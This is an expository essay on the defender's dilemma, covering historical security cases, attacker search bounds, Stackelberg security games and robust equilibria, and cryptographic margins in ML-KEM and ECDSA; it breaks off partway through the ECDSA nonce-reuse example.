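# Attackers, defenders and the cost of the last gaps in a nearly complete defence

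## The claim that an attacker needs only one flaw

In computer security, the *defender's dilemma* is the claim that an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system, while the defender must fix them all. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of possible attacks. The attacks it fails to stop are its *residual gap*. If the claim holds without limit, a patient attacker will keep searching until they find an attack in that gap, and the defence is worth little more than one that stops half. If the claim holds only under certain conditions, the defence may already provide most of the available safety, and closing the last gaps may cost more than it saves.

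### Where the claim comes from

The best-known wording of the claim comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Shortly before 3am on 12 October 1984, an IRA bomb targeting the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, exploded at the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, during the Conservative Party conference. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that it killed five people and injured more than 30. Thatcher escaped unhurt, although the blast destroyed her bathroom, according to the republican newspaper An Phoblacht. The IRA claimed responsibility later that morning in a statement reprinted by the news site The Journal. It said "We only have to be lucky once" and that Thatcher's side would have to be lucky always.

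The plot only partly fits the wording. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* recounts that the bomber hid the device in the hotel 24 days ahead on a long timer. The police therefore had more than three weeks to find it and did not. But the bomb went off without killing Thatcher, the IRA never did kill her, and the police later caught the man who planted it. The famous sentence is also weak evidence because it was a threat.

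People who broke into computers for a living had reached a similar view some years before. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described the work of "tiger teams", official groups that tried to break into computers the US military was considering trusting with secrets. The testers logged in as legitimate users with limited access, and in every test that Schell took part in, they found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine they asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. Multics, an operating system with the best security design the team had met, checked each request before carrying it out, but a user could change the request between the check and the execution. Honeywell, the manufacturer, fixed every flaw the team had reported, but the fixes created a new flaw through which the team broke in again, so repairs do not always shrink the residual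 gap. Schell also warned against taking comfort from a clean record, since the Germans had trusted their Enigma cipher throughout a war in which the British were reading it. His cases are good evidence that weak defences fall quickly, but they cover only a handful of systems from the 1970s, none anywhere near 99.9% secure, so they are poor evidence about strong defences.

The phrase "defender's dilemma" was in print in computer security by December 2002. O'Reilly's contents list for the second edition of *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, includes a heading on the attacker's advantage and the defender's dilemma, with four principles under it. The first is that defenders must guard every point while attackers pick the weakest. The other three are that defenders can prepare only for attacks they know of, must stay alert all the time, and must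 keep to the rules, while attackers face none of these limits. Cohen (2003), in a review of the book, disputed the list. He thought the second principle was a good example of what happens to programmers who work without a "design basis", and he asked what rules the fourth referred to. He presumably meant that a system built to a clear model of what it must never allow can withstand attacks nobody has thought of.

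By 2009 the idea was common property. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, supposed that everyone knew it, and put it in one sentence: an intruder who exploits a single victim can compromise the whole enterprise. (He set against it an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to spot only one trace of the intruder.)

The phrase then became the title of a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For *The Defender's Dilemma* (2015), Libicki, Ablon and Webb interviewed 18 chief information security officers, most of whom thought that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The researchers acknowledged that this was a small sample of opinion. Their own analysis was milder than the title. They assumed that hackers weigh the effort of breaking in against the gain, so an organisation can put off many of them without being impenetrable.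 They wrote that a system has to come close to impenetrable only against a state intelligence service set on getting in. In RAND's *Companies Are Making Cybersecurity a Greater Priority* (2015), Ablon said that defenders could currently do no better than make attacks expensive.

Security Boulevard's *Time to Retire a Cybersecurity Cliché* (2021), a trade article, rejects both halves of the saying as flawed, arguing that attackers work hard at their trade. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict, including "Attackers only need one success", and nine that defenders do. In Lohn's reading of the literature, scholars lean towards the attacker but have reached no consensus.

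### Three assumptions inside the claim

Much of the disagreement arises because the claim combines three assumptions: that the attacker can find the remaining flaw at a bearable cost, that one success is enough, and that the defender gets no chance to respond. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Lohn imagines a strong defender who has found and fixed one million likely flaws and techniques, and a weak attacker who has found one thousand. If even one of the thousand lies outside the million, the attacker has a way in. The likelihood of this depends on how much the two searches overlap. If both sides draw at random from the same pool and the defender's million make up 99.9% of it, the attacker has about a 63% chance of holding at least one unfixed flaw, after a search a thousand times smaller. If instead the better searcher finds everything the worse one finds, and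 more, the attacker's chance is zero. Lohn offers both versions and does not choose between them. Measurement has to settle which is right, and records of how often two parties find the same flaw are relevant evidence.

Whether one success is enough depends on what the attacker wants and how the defender has built the system. Heartbleed, a software flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers read other users' private information directly from web servers, and Lohn cites it as a case where one flaw was enough. Those servers were built to give people their own data, so few further defences stood in the way. More often an attacker faces a *layered defence* and has to get past several barriers in one campaign, such as the firewall, the antivirus software and the monitoring of unusual behaviour. Attackers who want to stay inside a network may have to succeed again each time the defenders remove them.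 Defenders can also limit the damage in advance with secure backups, manual controls or paper ballots.

Lohn accepts that a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, unless it alerts the defender and reveals the attacker's methods or equipment, which makes the next attempt harder. The defender can also win by causing enough delay if the attacker needs a result before a crisis ends.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

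How hard the gap is to find depends mainly on how the attacker searches. Suppose a filter lets through 1 harmful input in 1,000,000. That figure describes its *average-case performance*, which is how well it does on inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. Its *worst-case performance*, which is how well it does on the input it handles worst, is total failure, because some harmful inputs pass every time.

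An attacker who tries harmful inputs at random fails on each try with probability 1 - p, where p is the share that gets through. All of N independent tries fail with probability (1 - p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^N

With p at one in a million, the attacker's chance of at least one success reaches one half at about 693,000 tries. At a cent a try, that costs a little under $7,000, which would deter a prankster but not a state. An attacker who can compute where the error lies, perhaps by working backwards from a copy of the filter, needs only one try.

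A defender who reacts changes the first attacker's prospects far more than the second's. Suppose that each failed try carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that a random searcher ever succeeds is then p / (p + (1 - p)d), where d is the chance of detection per failure, and it comes to about 1%. More money does not help, because further tries bring further risk. The attacker who has computed the answer makes no failed tries and runs none of that risk. (If people who have been shut out can return under new names, the protection mostly disappears.)

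Cohen pointed out that *Writing Secure Code* confused the two kinds of performance. To guard against denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unusable by overloading it, the manual advised programmers to test their routines on various inputs and speed up the slow routines. Cohen replied that a routine can be fast on almost every input and very slow on a few. He wrote that testing will almost certainly miss those few inputs and that a good attacker will find them. He wanted programmers to use complexity analysis, the mathematics of how running time grows with input size, because it also covers the worst case.

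### How far an average carries over to an attacker

Most attackers fall somewhere between blind guessing and perfect knowledge, and a simple inequality covers the whole range. Let D(x) be the probability that input x turns up in ordinary use, Q(x) the probability that the attacker submits it, and L(x) the loss it causes, which is never negative. Let w be the largest value that Q(x)/D(x) takes for any input: the greatest factor by which the attacker can over-weight an input compared with ordinary use. Since Q(x) is at most w × D(x) for every x, multiplying both sides by L(x) and adding up over all inputs gives

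sum of Q(x)L(x) ≤ w × sum of D(x)L(x)

When the attacker chooses the inputs, the expected loss is at most w times the average loss. The following figures are for the filter above and count each harmful input that gets through as a loss of 1.

| Largest over-weighting factor (w) | Most that can get through per try | Fewest tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random tries) | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 |
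| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 6,930 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | every one | 1 |

An attacker who over-weights exactly the inputs on which the filter fails reaches the bound, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the attacker. The bound gives a defender two ways to lower the expected loss. The defender can make the filter's errors rarer or hold down w, for instance by keeping the filter's workings secret so that attackers have to guess where its errors lie.

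The bound fails for an input that never occurs in ordinary use, because D(x) is then zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and the average gives no protection. The Multics flaw was probably close to this case. Hardly any ordinary user would alter a request in the instant between its approval and its execution, so years of trouble-free use would have revealed almost nothing about what happened when a tiger team did it on purpose.

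### Proportional and threshold loss

The harm from a residual gap also depends on how losses add up. Under *proportional loss*, harm grows in step with the number of successful attacks. Suppose a bank blocks 99.9% of fraudulent card payments, each worth $100. Out of 3,000 attempts, about three get through, and the bank loses about $300 instead of $300,000. It would not be worth spending $1,000 to stop those three. Libicki and colleagues reason this way in their model of an organisation's costs, where losses equal the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the value at risk. They argue that an organisation should minimise the sum of its security spending and expected losses, so one that spends a dollar to save 99 cents is probably making a mistake.

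Under *threshold loss*, a single successful attack does complete or nearly complete harm. Schell feared, for example, that an enemy could get at the targeting plans for nuclear missiles through a computer. With the same 99.9% defence and the same 3,000 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 95%. To hold that chance to 1%, the defence could let through no more than about 1 attempt in 300,000. The size of the gap still matters as long as the number of attempts is limited. Against the 99.9% defence, a spy who gets only one attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success.

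Many real losses fall between the two. The security officers Libicki and colleagues interviewed worried more about damage to their organisation's reputation than about the particular data at stake. A first public breach probably does much of that damage by itself, so the loss is closer to a threshold loss than it would seem from the number of stolen records.

### The question and the evidence on it

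This section examines whether an opponent exploits every gap, however small. It starts with theory. In a game with fixed rules, one can calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. The section then covers proofs in cryptography and verified software, which limit what any attacker can do within a stated model, and models of the race between people who look for software flaws to exploit and people who look for them to fix. Next, it reviews experiments on programs that play poker and Go, on image classifiers, and on the safeguards of language models, where researchers can attack one system many times and count the successes. It ends with field records of software vulnerabilities, network intrusions and missile attacks. These involve real stakes and real opponents, but nobody has a full count of the attacks that failed or that attackers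 decided against.

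## Game theory: what a small shortfall costs against the best opponent

Game theory is the mathematics of contests in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, there is a firm limit on how much a nearly perfect defender can lose to the best possible attacker. But in security their interests are often only partly opposed, and then a tiny change in the defence can multiply the defender's loss by ten.

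### A guard with ten doors

Suppose a guard has to protect a building with ten doors and can cover nine each night. A burglar tries one door and gets in if it is the one left uncovered. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss.

If the guard leaves the same door open every night and the burglar can see which one it is, the burglar always gets in, even though the guard covers 90% of the doors. The guard does much better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random according to fixed probabilities. The burglar's best response is to try the door most likely to be open. Exactly one door is open each night, so the ten probabilities add up to 1 and at least one must be 10% or higher. The guard therefore does best by leaving each door open with equal probability, and the burglar then gets in 10% of the time, whichever door he tries.

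The burglar can also secure 10% against any guard by picking a door at random. Neither side can do better against an opponent who plays well, so 10% is the *value* of the game. A pair of strategies like these, where neither side can gain by switching, is a *Nash equilibrium*. The minimax theorem, set out in *Approximate exploitability* (2020), states that in a two-player zero-sum game the best result one player can guarantee equals the best result the other can hold them to. The guard can therefore publish the probabilities and lose nothing, provided nobody learns the night's draw in advance.

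Suppose a careless guard covers nine of the ten doors every night, but leaves the side door open 12% of the time and each of the others about 9.8%. The burglar tries the side door and gets in 12% of the time. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability as the best-response payoff minus the value of the game. That is 2 percentage points for the careless guard and 90 for the guard who also covers nine doors a night but always leaves the same one open.

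Even those 2 points are hard to gain, because a burglar who does not know which door is weak has to watch the building to find out. If he could see every night which door was open, he would need about 1,760 nights, nearly five years, before the side door's expected lead over any one other door reached twice its standard error (the usual measure of chance variation).

### Why a shortfall of ε costs at most ε

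Let u(x, y) be the defender's average payoff when the defender plays the mixed strategy x and the attacker plays y, and let v be the value of the game to the defender. Suppose x is within ε of the minimax optimum, which means that its worst result against any attacker is no lower than v - ε. Then for every attacker strategy y

u(x, y) ≥ (the lowest payoff x gets against any attacker) ≥ v - ε

The defender's worst-case expected payoff is a minimum over all attackers, so no attacker can push it lower. This minimum is within ε of v, the most any defender can guarantee, so the expected shortfall is at most ε per game. Over N games it is at most Nε, even if the attacker studies every earlier game, as long as the defender makes a fresh random draw each time.

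Researchers often start from a pair of strategies instead of one. In an *ε-equilibrium*, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) defines it, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Each strategy in such a pair has an exploitability of at most 2ε. The attacker's strategy holds every defender to at most u(x, y) + ε, so v is no higher than that, and the defender's strategy never yields less than u(x, y) - ε. (Published figures also use different scales. *Easy as ABCs* adds up the two players' possible gains from switching, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) takes their average, which is half as large.)

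The bound also covers a defender who plays perfectly except in a random share s of games. Such a defender falls short by at most s times the difference between the game's value and the worst possible payoff. For example, if the guard with the even draw falls asleep on a random 1% of nights and leaves all ten doors open, the burglar's chance rises from 10% to 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 10.9%.

This argument fails if the attacker can tell when the lapse is happening. A burglar who can hear snoring waits about 100 nights on average and then breaks in. The same problem arises within a single long game. A program that plays perfectly in 99.9% of the positions it usually encounters can still lose every game to an opponent who knows how to steer play into the other 0.1%. Such a program has excellent average-case performance but high exploitability, and the proof concerns only exploitability.

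### When the burglar can come back

Suppose the building holds a single painting, which makes its theft a threshold loss, and the burglar can return every night without risk. By the formula for repeated tries, he has a 90% chance of getting in within 22 nights, even against the guard who draws evenly. Against the careless guard, who leaves the side door open 12% of the time, he has a 94% chance. Training the careless guard to play perfectly would therefore lower the risk by 4 percentage points, to 90%.

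Those 90 points come from the value of the game. The guard cannot reduce them by guarding better, but the owner can by changing the rules. If anyone who tries a covered door goes to prison, the burglar gets one try and his chance is back to 10%. If the painting sits behind a second ring of ten doors with its own guard and its own draw, each try succeeds 1% of the time, and 22 tries give about a 20% chance.

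Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, define *defensibility* as the extra value that survives an attack because of a given investment in defence, as a fraction of the system's full value. In their simplest case, the defender can protect any asset perfectly, and an optimising attacker chooses an unprotected one. If there are 100 equally valuable assets and the attacker can destroy one, protecting 99 does not reduce the loss, because the attacker destroys the one left unprotected. The same protection would cut the expected loss from a random threat, such as an accident, by 99%. Bier and Gutfraind give knife and car attacks as real cases in which an attacker can always find an undefended target. Where defensibility is low, they recommend spending on deterrence or emergency response instead.

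In their simplest case, the attacker knows which asset is unprotected, as with the guard who always leaves the same door open. If the defender could secretly move the protection around at random, covering 99 of the 100 assets would cut the attacker's chance of finding the unprotected one to 1%. This is possible with patrols but not with concrete barriers, which can't be moved overnight.

### When the defender commits first

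Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals, who ride armed on commercial flights, have used a similar one since October 2009. Both programs are based on *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender leads by spreading limited resources over a set of targets, and the attacker then picks a target. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, explain that the attacker may know the probabilities behind the patrols but not where the police will be on a given day.

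Security games are mostly not zero-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) points out that none of the deployed ones is. An attacker may care about propaganda or the cost of the operation, which may matter little to the defender. Both sides may be better off if the attacker gives up on a heavily defended, sensitive target and hits an undefended one of little value.

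In such a game the defender can gain by influencing which target the attacker chooses, but a small error can lead the attacker to choose a target that is worse for the defender. Suppose one patrol guards two targets, A and B, covering A on some days and B on the others, so the two coverage probabilities add up to 1. The attacker values the targets equally and picks the one with less coverage. The defender loses 1 if A falls and 10 if B falls.

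| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Target attacked | Defender's expected loss | How much more the attacker could value B and still attack A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | B | 5.10 | (attacks B already) |
| 50% | 50% | either | 0.50 or 5.00 | not at all |
| 49% | 51% | A | 0.51 | 4% |
| 45% | 55% | A | 0.55 | 22% |
| 40% | 60% | A | 0.60 | 50% |
| 9.1% | 90.9% | A | 0.91 | 900% |

Moving 2 points of coverage from B to A raises the defender's loss from 0.51 to 5.1, because the attacker switches from A to B at 50%. In the ten-door game, a 2-point shift raises the burglar's success rate by at most 2 points, because that rate changes smoothly with the guard's probabilities.

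The ε bound still holds if the defender ignores the attacker's motives and plans for the worst case. With 9.1% coverage on A and 90.9% on B, the loss is 0.91 whichever target the attacker chooses, and a small change in coverage raises the worst-case loss only slightly. The defender can do better than 0.91 only by predicting what the attacker wants, and the bound does not apply to that extra gain.

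The defender can gain a lot by committing publicly to a coverage plan. If the attacker could not observe the coverage, in equilibrium the defender would split it evenly and the attacker would choose A 10 times in 11, giving an expected loss of 0.91. Committing publicly to 49% and 51% cuts this to 0.51. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved that, in general, the set of payoffs open to a leader who commits first is at least as good as the set available when both sides move at once.

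A defender may not know whether the attacker watches the patrols at all. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if every patrol can skip any of the targets on its route, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who does not watch, so the defender can use it in either case. The airport police meet this condition, but the air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. In simulated games without the condition, the two strategies still nearly always matched, but they differed in a relatively large number of games once the attacker could hit several targets.

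### Ties and the safety margin

At 50% each, the attacker is indifferent between A and B, and the defender loses 0.5 if the attacker picks A and 5 if it picks B. The standard solution of a Stackelberg game, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender would prefer. This is an odd assumption, but it is usually justified on the grounds that the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer A by moving a tiny amount of coverage from A to B. If we assume instead that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is worse for the defender, the game has no exact solution. The defender's loss gets closer to 0.5 as the coverage gets closer to an even split, but at exactly an even split the loss is 5.

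Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that a defender cannot always break a tie between targets by shifting a sliver of coverage. A patrol that covers several targets at once may be unable to adjust its coverage of one without changing the others. Ties matter a great deal in practice because a program that wastes no resources usually makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker.

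One of their examples has four targets and one patrol, which covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The attacker gains 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a successful attack on targets 1 to 4 respectively, and loses 1, 2, 3 and 8 from a failed one. The defender gains 100 by stopping an attack on target 2 and loses nothing if that attack succeeds. The other three targets matter less to the defender, whose highest reward for them is 30.

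Let c be the share of days on which the patrol covers the group of three. The attacker's expected gains on targets 1, 2 and 3 are then 1 - 2c, 2(1 - 2c) and 3(1 - 2c). At c = 50% all three are zero, so he is indifferent. In the standard solution he attacks target 2, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 50. But his best choice is target 3 if c is slightly below 50% and target 1 if it is slightly above. No value of c makes him strictly prefer target 2, and the defender can be sure of only about 0.

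Guo and colleagues' remedy is to consider only targets that the defender can make the attacker's strict favourite, find the best strategy among these, and add a small safety margin. In the example, the patrol should cover the group of three on slightly more than 9 days in 14. The attacker then prefers target 4, and the defender's expected payoff is about 8.8. The method takes almost the same computing time as the standard one.

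Guo and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises. In ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols, the standard solution overstated the payoff the defender could guarantee in 18% to 38% of randomly generated games. In 4% to 14% of the games, a different strategy would have guaranteed more. These shares are probably too high for real security problems, because the payoffs were whole numbers between -5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences among them common. Von Stengel and Zamir had shown that in games without such coincidences the leader's payoff does not depend on how the follower breaks ties.

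Near-coincidences are still a practical danger. Suppose a failed attack on target 2 lost the attacker 1.99 instead of 2. The defender could make target 2 the attacker's strict favourite, but only by holding c within about a quarter of a percentage point of 50%, and the attacker would prefer it by no more than 0.005. To rely on that preference, the defender would need to know the attacker's payoffs to the third decimal place. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) extends the analysis to players who care about risk. An optimistic solution always exists there too, but its existence does not justify assuming that ties go the defender's way.

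### Attackers who are only roughly rational

Real attackers make mistakes, but in a zero-sum game these can't hurt the defender. Pita and colleagues proved that the minimax strategy is still optimal for the defender if the attacker settles for any option within some distance of his best one, because every other option leaves the defender at least as well off.

The attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender. With 49% coverage on A and 51% on B, an attacker who does not notice the difference may well pick B, which raises the expected loss from 0.51 to 4.9. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, worked out how much a defender has to give up to be safe from this. They assume that the attacker considers every option whose payoff is less than δ below his best and picks the one that is worst for the defender.

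Their result depends on a quantity Δ, the *inducibility gap*. It is the largest number such that, for each option the attacker has, the defender can find some strategy that makes him prefer it to every other option by at least Δ. With all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and with δ smaller than Δ, the defender can secure at least

(payoff of the standard solution) - δ/Δ

The proof builds the safety margin by mixing two strategies. Let x be the standard strategy and j the option that the attacker takes in reply. By the definition of Δ, there is another strategy z under which he prefers j by at least Δ. The defender gives z a weight of δ/Δ and x the rest. Under x the attacker likes j at least as much as any other option, and under z he prefers it by at least Δ, so under the mixture he prefers it by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ. Even an attacker who overlooks differences smaller than δ will therefore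 choose j. The defender gives up at most δ/Δ, because that is the weight on z and payoffs differ by at most 1.

In the game with targets A and B, x is the even split, z puts all the coverage on B, and Δ is 1. For an attacker who overlooks differences below 0.05, the mixture puts 47.5% of the coverage on A and 52.5% on B. The defender then loses 0.525, only 0.025 more than the ideal.

This is close to the ε bound, but it requires Δ to be larger than δ and the defender to change strategy. In the game with four targets and one patrol, Δ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. When δ is at least as large as Δ, the defender's payoff can drop suddenly. Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which both the unadjusted standard strategy and the strategy that prepares for the worst target fall short of the best robust one by at least a quarter of the whole payoff scale. Finding the best robust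 strategy is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method stays fast on every large game. It is manageable when the attacker has only a few options.

Attackers may also be perfectly rational but poorly informed. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied followers who see only a limited number of the leader's past moves and respond to the frequencies they have seen. In zero-sum games this never hurts the leader and sometimes helps. In most other games where the best commitment is a mixed strategy, they proved that the leader no longer gets that commitment's payoff if the follower is even slightly uncertain about what the leader is doing. Their remedy is again to move the commitment slightly away from the point at which the attacker would switch.

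How far to move depends on how much the attacker sees. Suppose he watches the patrol for 100 days and then attacks whichever target it covered less often, choosing A if the counts are equal. If the true coverage is 49% and 51%, he attacks B by chance about 38% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is about 2.2 instead of 0.51. If it is 40% and 60%, he attacks B less than 2% of the time, and the loss is about 0.66. A margin that is large enough against a well-informed attacker can therefore be far too small against a poorly informed one. A defender who has settled on 49% and 51% would want the attacker to know it, whereas the owner of a filter benefits from secrecy.

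Pita and colleagues tested such margins on people. In their game, three pirates guarded eight doors, to match the eight terminals at Los Angeles, and each subject tried to steal the treasure behind one door without meeting a pirate. The 218 subjects played 2,960 games against six methods of placing the pirates, with varying amounts of information about the pirates' habits. One was the method behind the airport's own schedule, which is optimal if attackers are perfectly rational and perfectly informed. Another method earned significantly more by allowing for near-best choices and for *anchoring*, the tendency of people to begin by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely and to adjust too slowly. In some cases even simple rules, such as placing the pirates completely at random, may have beaten the existing method. Terrorists who plan an attack for months may calculate better than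 these subjects did, but the experiment is still good evidence that a strategy that is optimal on paper can do worse than a cruder one against real people.

### Whether a real defence is near the optimum

Every guarantee so far depends on knowing the game, including everything each side can do and what each outcome is worth to them. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that the usual assumption, that both sides know each other's payoffs, is "at best an approximation of the truth". The bounds describe what follows if a defence is within ε of the best possible one, but they cannot establish that any particular defence is that close.

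Poker's rules are fixed and public, but the equilibrium payoff in large versions of the game is too hard to compute, according to *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018). Researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses in a strategy, as they have done with poker and Go programs. The opponent's winnings give only a lower limit on the strategy's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

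Outside board and card games, nobody has a complete list of the attacker's moves. Suppose the building with ten doors also has a window that the guard has never thought about. The best possible guard, covering nine of the eleven ways in each night, would hold the burglar to 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. The careless guard calculates an exploitability of 2 points from a plan that shows only the doors, and leaves the window unguarded every night. A burglar who knows about the window always gets in, so the careless guard's true exploitability is about 82 points.

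## Defences with a proof: cryptography and verified software

Cryptographers, and engineers who verify software, try to avoid working from an incomplete plan. They write down everything an attacker can do, in a description called the *model*, and then prove a limit on what any such attacker can achieve. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every attack within the model, including those nobody has thought of yet.

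### The gap that cryptographers accept

Any cipher with a key of fixed length has a residual gap, because an attacker may guess the key. Cryptographers measure the gap by the attacker's *advantage*. In one common definition, the attacker hands over two messages, gets back the encryption of one of them, and has to say which one it was. An attacker who answers correctly with probability p has an advantage of

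2p - 1

An attacker's advantage is 0 if they guess blindly and are right half the time, and 1 if they are always right. Like exploitability, advantage compares the best opponent's result with a baseline, but only attackers with limited computing time count.

An attacker's advantage is *negligible* if, for every number c, it falls below 1/n^c once the key length n is large enough. The function 2^-n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. A negligible advantage remains negligible even if the attacker repeats the attack n^5 times, because repetition multiplies the chance of success by at most n^5. A fixed error rate, like the filter's one in a million, does not give this protection against repeated attempts. Each extra bit of key also doubles the number of keys to search, while adding almost nothing to the user's work.

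Negligibility describes how an attacker's advantage shrinks as keys grow, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular key is long enough. Cryptographers measure that in *security bits*. A scheme has n bits of security if, roughly, an attacker who does T units of work gains an advantage of at most T/2^n. If a scheme has 128 bits of security, an attacker who does 2^100 units of work gains an advantage of at most about 1 in 268 million.

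Trying all 2^128 keys at 10^18 tries a second would take about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Even the fastest supercomputers would test keys more slowly than that, because they perform on the order of 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and testing one key takes many operations.

The margin shrinks if the attacker can attack many keys at once. Suppose a trillion connections (about 2^40), each with its own 128-bit key, all begin by encrypting the same known text. The attacker stores the trillion results in a table of about 18 terabytes, then encrypts the known text under one guessed key after another and looks up each result. Each guess tests all the keys together, so the attacker can expect to find one of them after about 2^88 guesses, which reduces the security from 128 bits to 88. At 10^18 guesses a second, the search takes about ten years.

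The attacker can't choose whose key turns up. If the loss is proportional to the number of connections broken, one in a trillion hardly matters, but if any one key would open the whole system, the 88-bit figure is the relevant one. Designers can restore the margin by mixing a different random value into each connection, so that an attacker can't use one table against all of them. They can also use 256-bit keys, which would still take 2^216 guesses to break one of a trillion targets.

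All these figures hold only if nobody finds a better method than guessing, and nobody has proved that no such method exists for the ciphers in common use. Most proofs in cryptography are conditional. They show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody has yet managed to solve. If the problem turns out to be easy, the proof is still correct but no longer gives any assurance that the scheme is secure.

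### Decryption failures in ML-KEM

Some schemes also have a small chance of failing without any attack. One is ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. NIST, the US government's standards agency, selected it to withstand quantum computers and defined it in the *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024).

ML-KEM is based on a problem called *learning with errors*, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Alice has a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations in them, each with a little random noise added. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no noise, but no known method can recover it from the noisy equations in a feasible time. To send Alice one bit, Bob combines the published equations into a new one and adds some noise of his own. He leaves the new equation nearly correct to send a 0, or shifts it far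 from correct to send a 1. Alice knows the secret, so she can check how far off the equation is and recover the bit.

The arithmetic in ML-KEM wraps around at 3,329, and Bob's shift is about half of that. Alice therefore misreads a bit if the combined noise exceeds about 832. She and Bob then end up with different keys, which NIST calls a *decapsulation failure*. NIST gives these rates for the three versions, which also differ in how strong their random values have to be:

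| Version | Strength of randomness required | Chance of failure per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | at least 128 bits | 2^-138.8 |
| ML-KEM-768 | at least 192 bits | 2^-164.8 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | at least 256 bits | 2^-174.8 |

The designers could have eliminated failures by using less noise or a larger modulus. But less noise makes the equations easier to solve, and a larger modulus makes the messages longer, so they accepted a small chance of failure.

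For honest users the gap is far smaller than it needs to be. If ten billion devices each ran a million ML-KEM-512 exchanges a second for a century, the chance of a single failure would be about 1 in 19 quadrillion. The designers set the rate so low because of attackers. A failure happens when Alice's secret and Bob's noise line up in an unlucky way, and an attacker who plays Bob knows the noise. When the connection breaks, he can infer that a failure has occurred and roughly which way the secret points. He can then pick noise that points the same way, which makes the next failure more likely, and after enough failures he can work out the key.

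ML-KEM makes this attack hard to start. Bob has to derive his noise by hashing (scrambling in a fixed, unpredictable way) a random message together with Alice's public key. After decrypting, Alice repeats his calculation and rejects the result if it differs from what he sent. So the attacker can't simply choose huge noise, but he can still generate many messages on his own computer and send only the one with the largest noise.

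Choosing the best of 2^a messages over-weights an input by a factor of at most 2^a, so by the inequality for over-weighted inputs, each message the attacker sends fails with a probability of at most 2^a × 2^-138.8. If he generated 2^128 messages in all, as many as there are 128-bit keys, he could expect at most 1/1,800 of a failure, so hunting for failures in ML-KEM-512 is at least as much work as guessing a 128-bit key. With the two larger parameter sets, it might in principle be less work than guessing the 192 or 256 bits of randomness that NIST requires, but the attacker would need about 2^165 messages or more, which is far more work than the 10^13-year search.

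PQShield (2026), a company that specialises in quantum-resistant cryptography, evaluated ML-KEM and judged its failure rate operationally safe. The rates are estimates, however, which NIST derived by assuming that hash functions behave like perfectly random ones. The proven limits are much weaker, at 2^-80 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-95 for ML-KEM-1024. NIST also warns that an implementation can follow the standard and still be insecure, and that the guarantees hold only if the parties keep their random values secret.

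### Biased random numbers in ECDSA

A leak of less than one bit in each of those random values can be fatal. The elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA) is a common way to sign messages, and Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020), a post by a security firm, warns that it can be very fragile. For each signature the signer draws a fresh random number, the *nonce*. Slides that Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2021) presented at a conference write the relation between the nonce k and the secret key x as

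k = z + h × x (mod q)

Here q is a fixed public number, and anyone can compute z and h from the signed message.

Each signature adds one equation and one new unknown, its own nonce, so perfectly random nonces give nothing away however many signatures the attacker collects. If the signer uses the same nonce twice, the two equations share it and the key follows by subtraction:

x = (z - z') / (h' - h) (mod q)

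If q = 101 and two signatures have z = 67, h = 5 and z' = 10, h' = 12, then x is 57/7 modulo 101. This equals 37, because 7 × 37 = 259, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 101.

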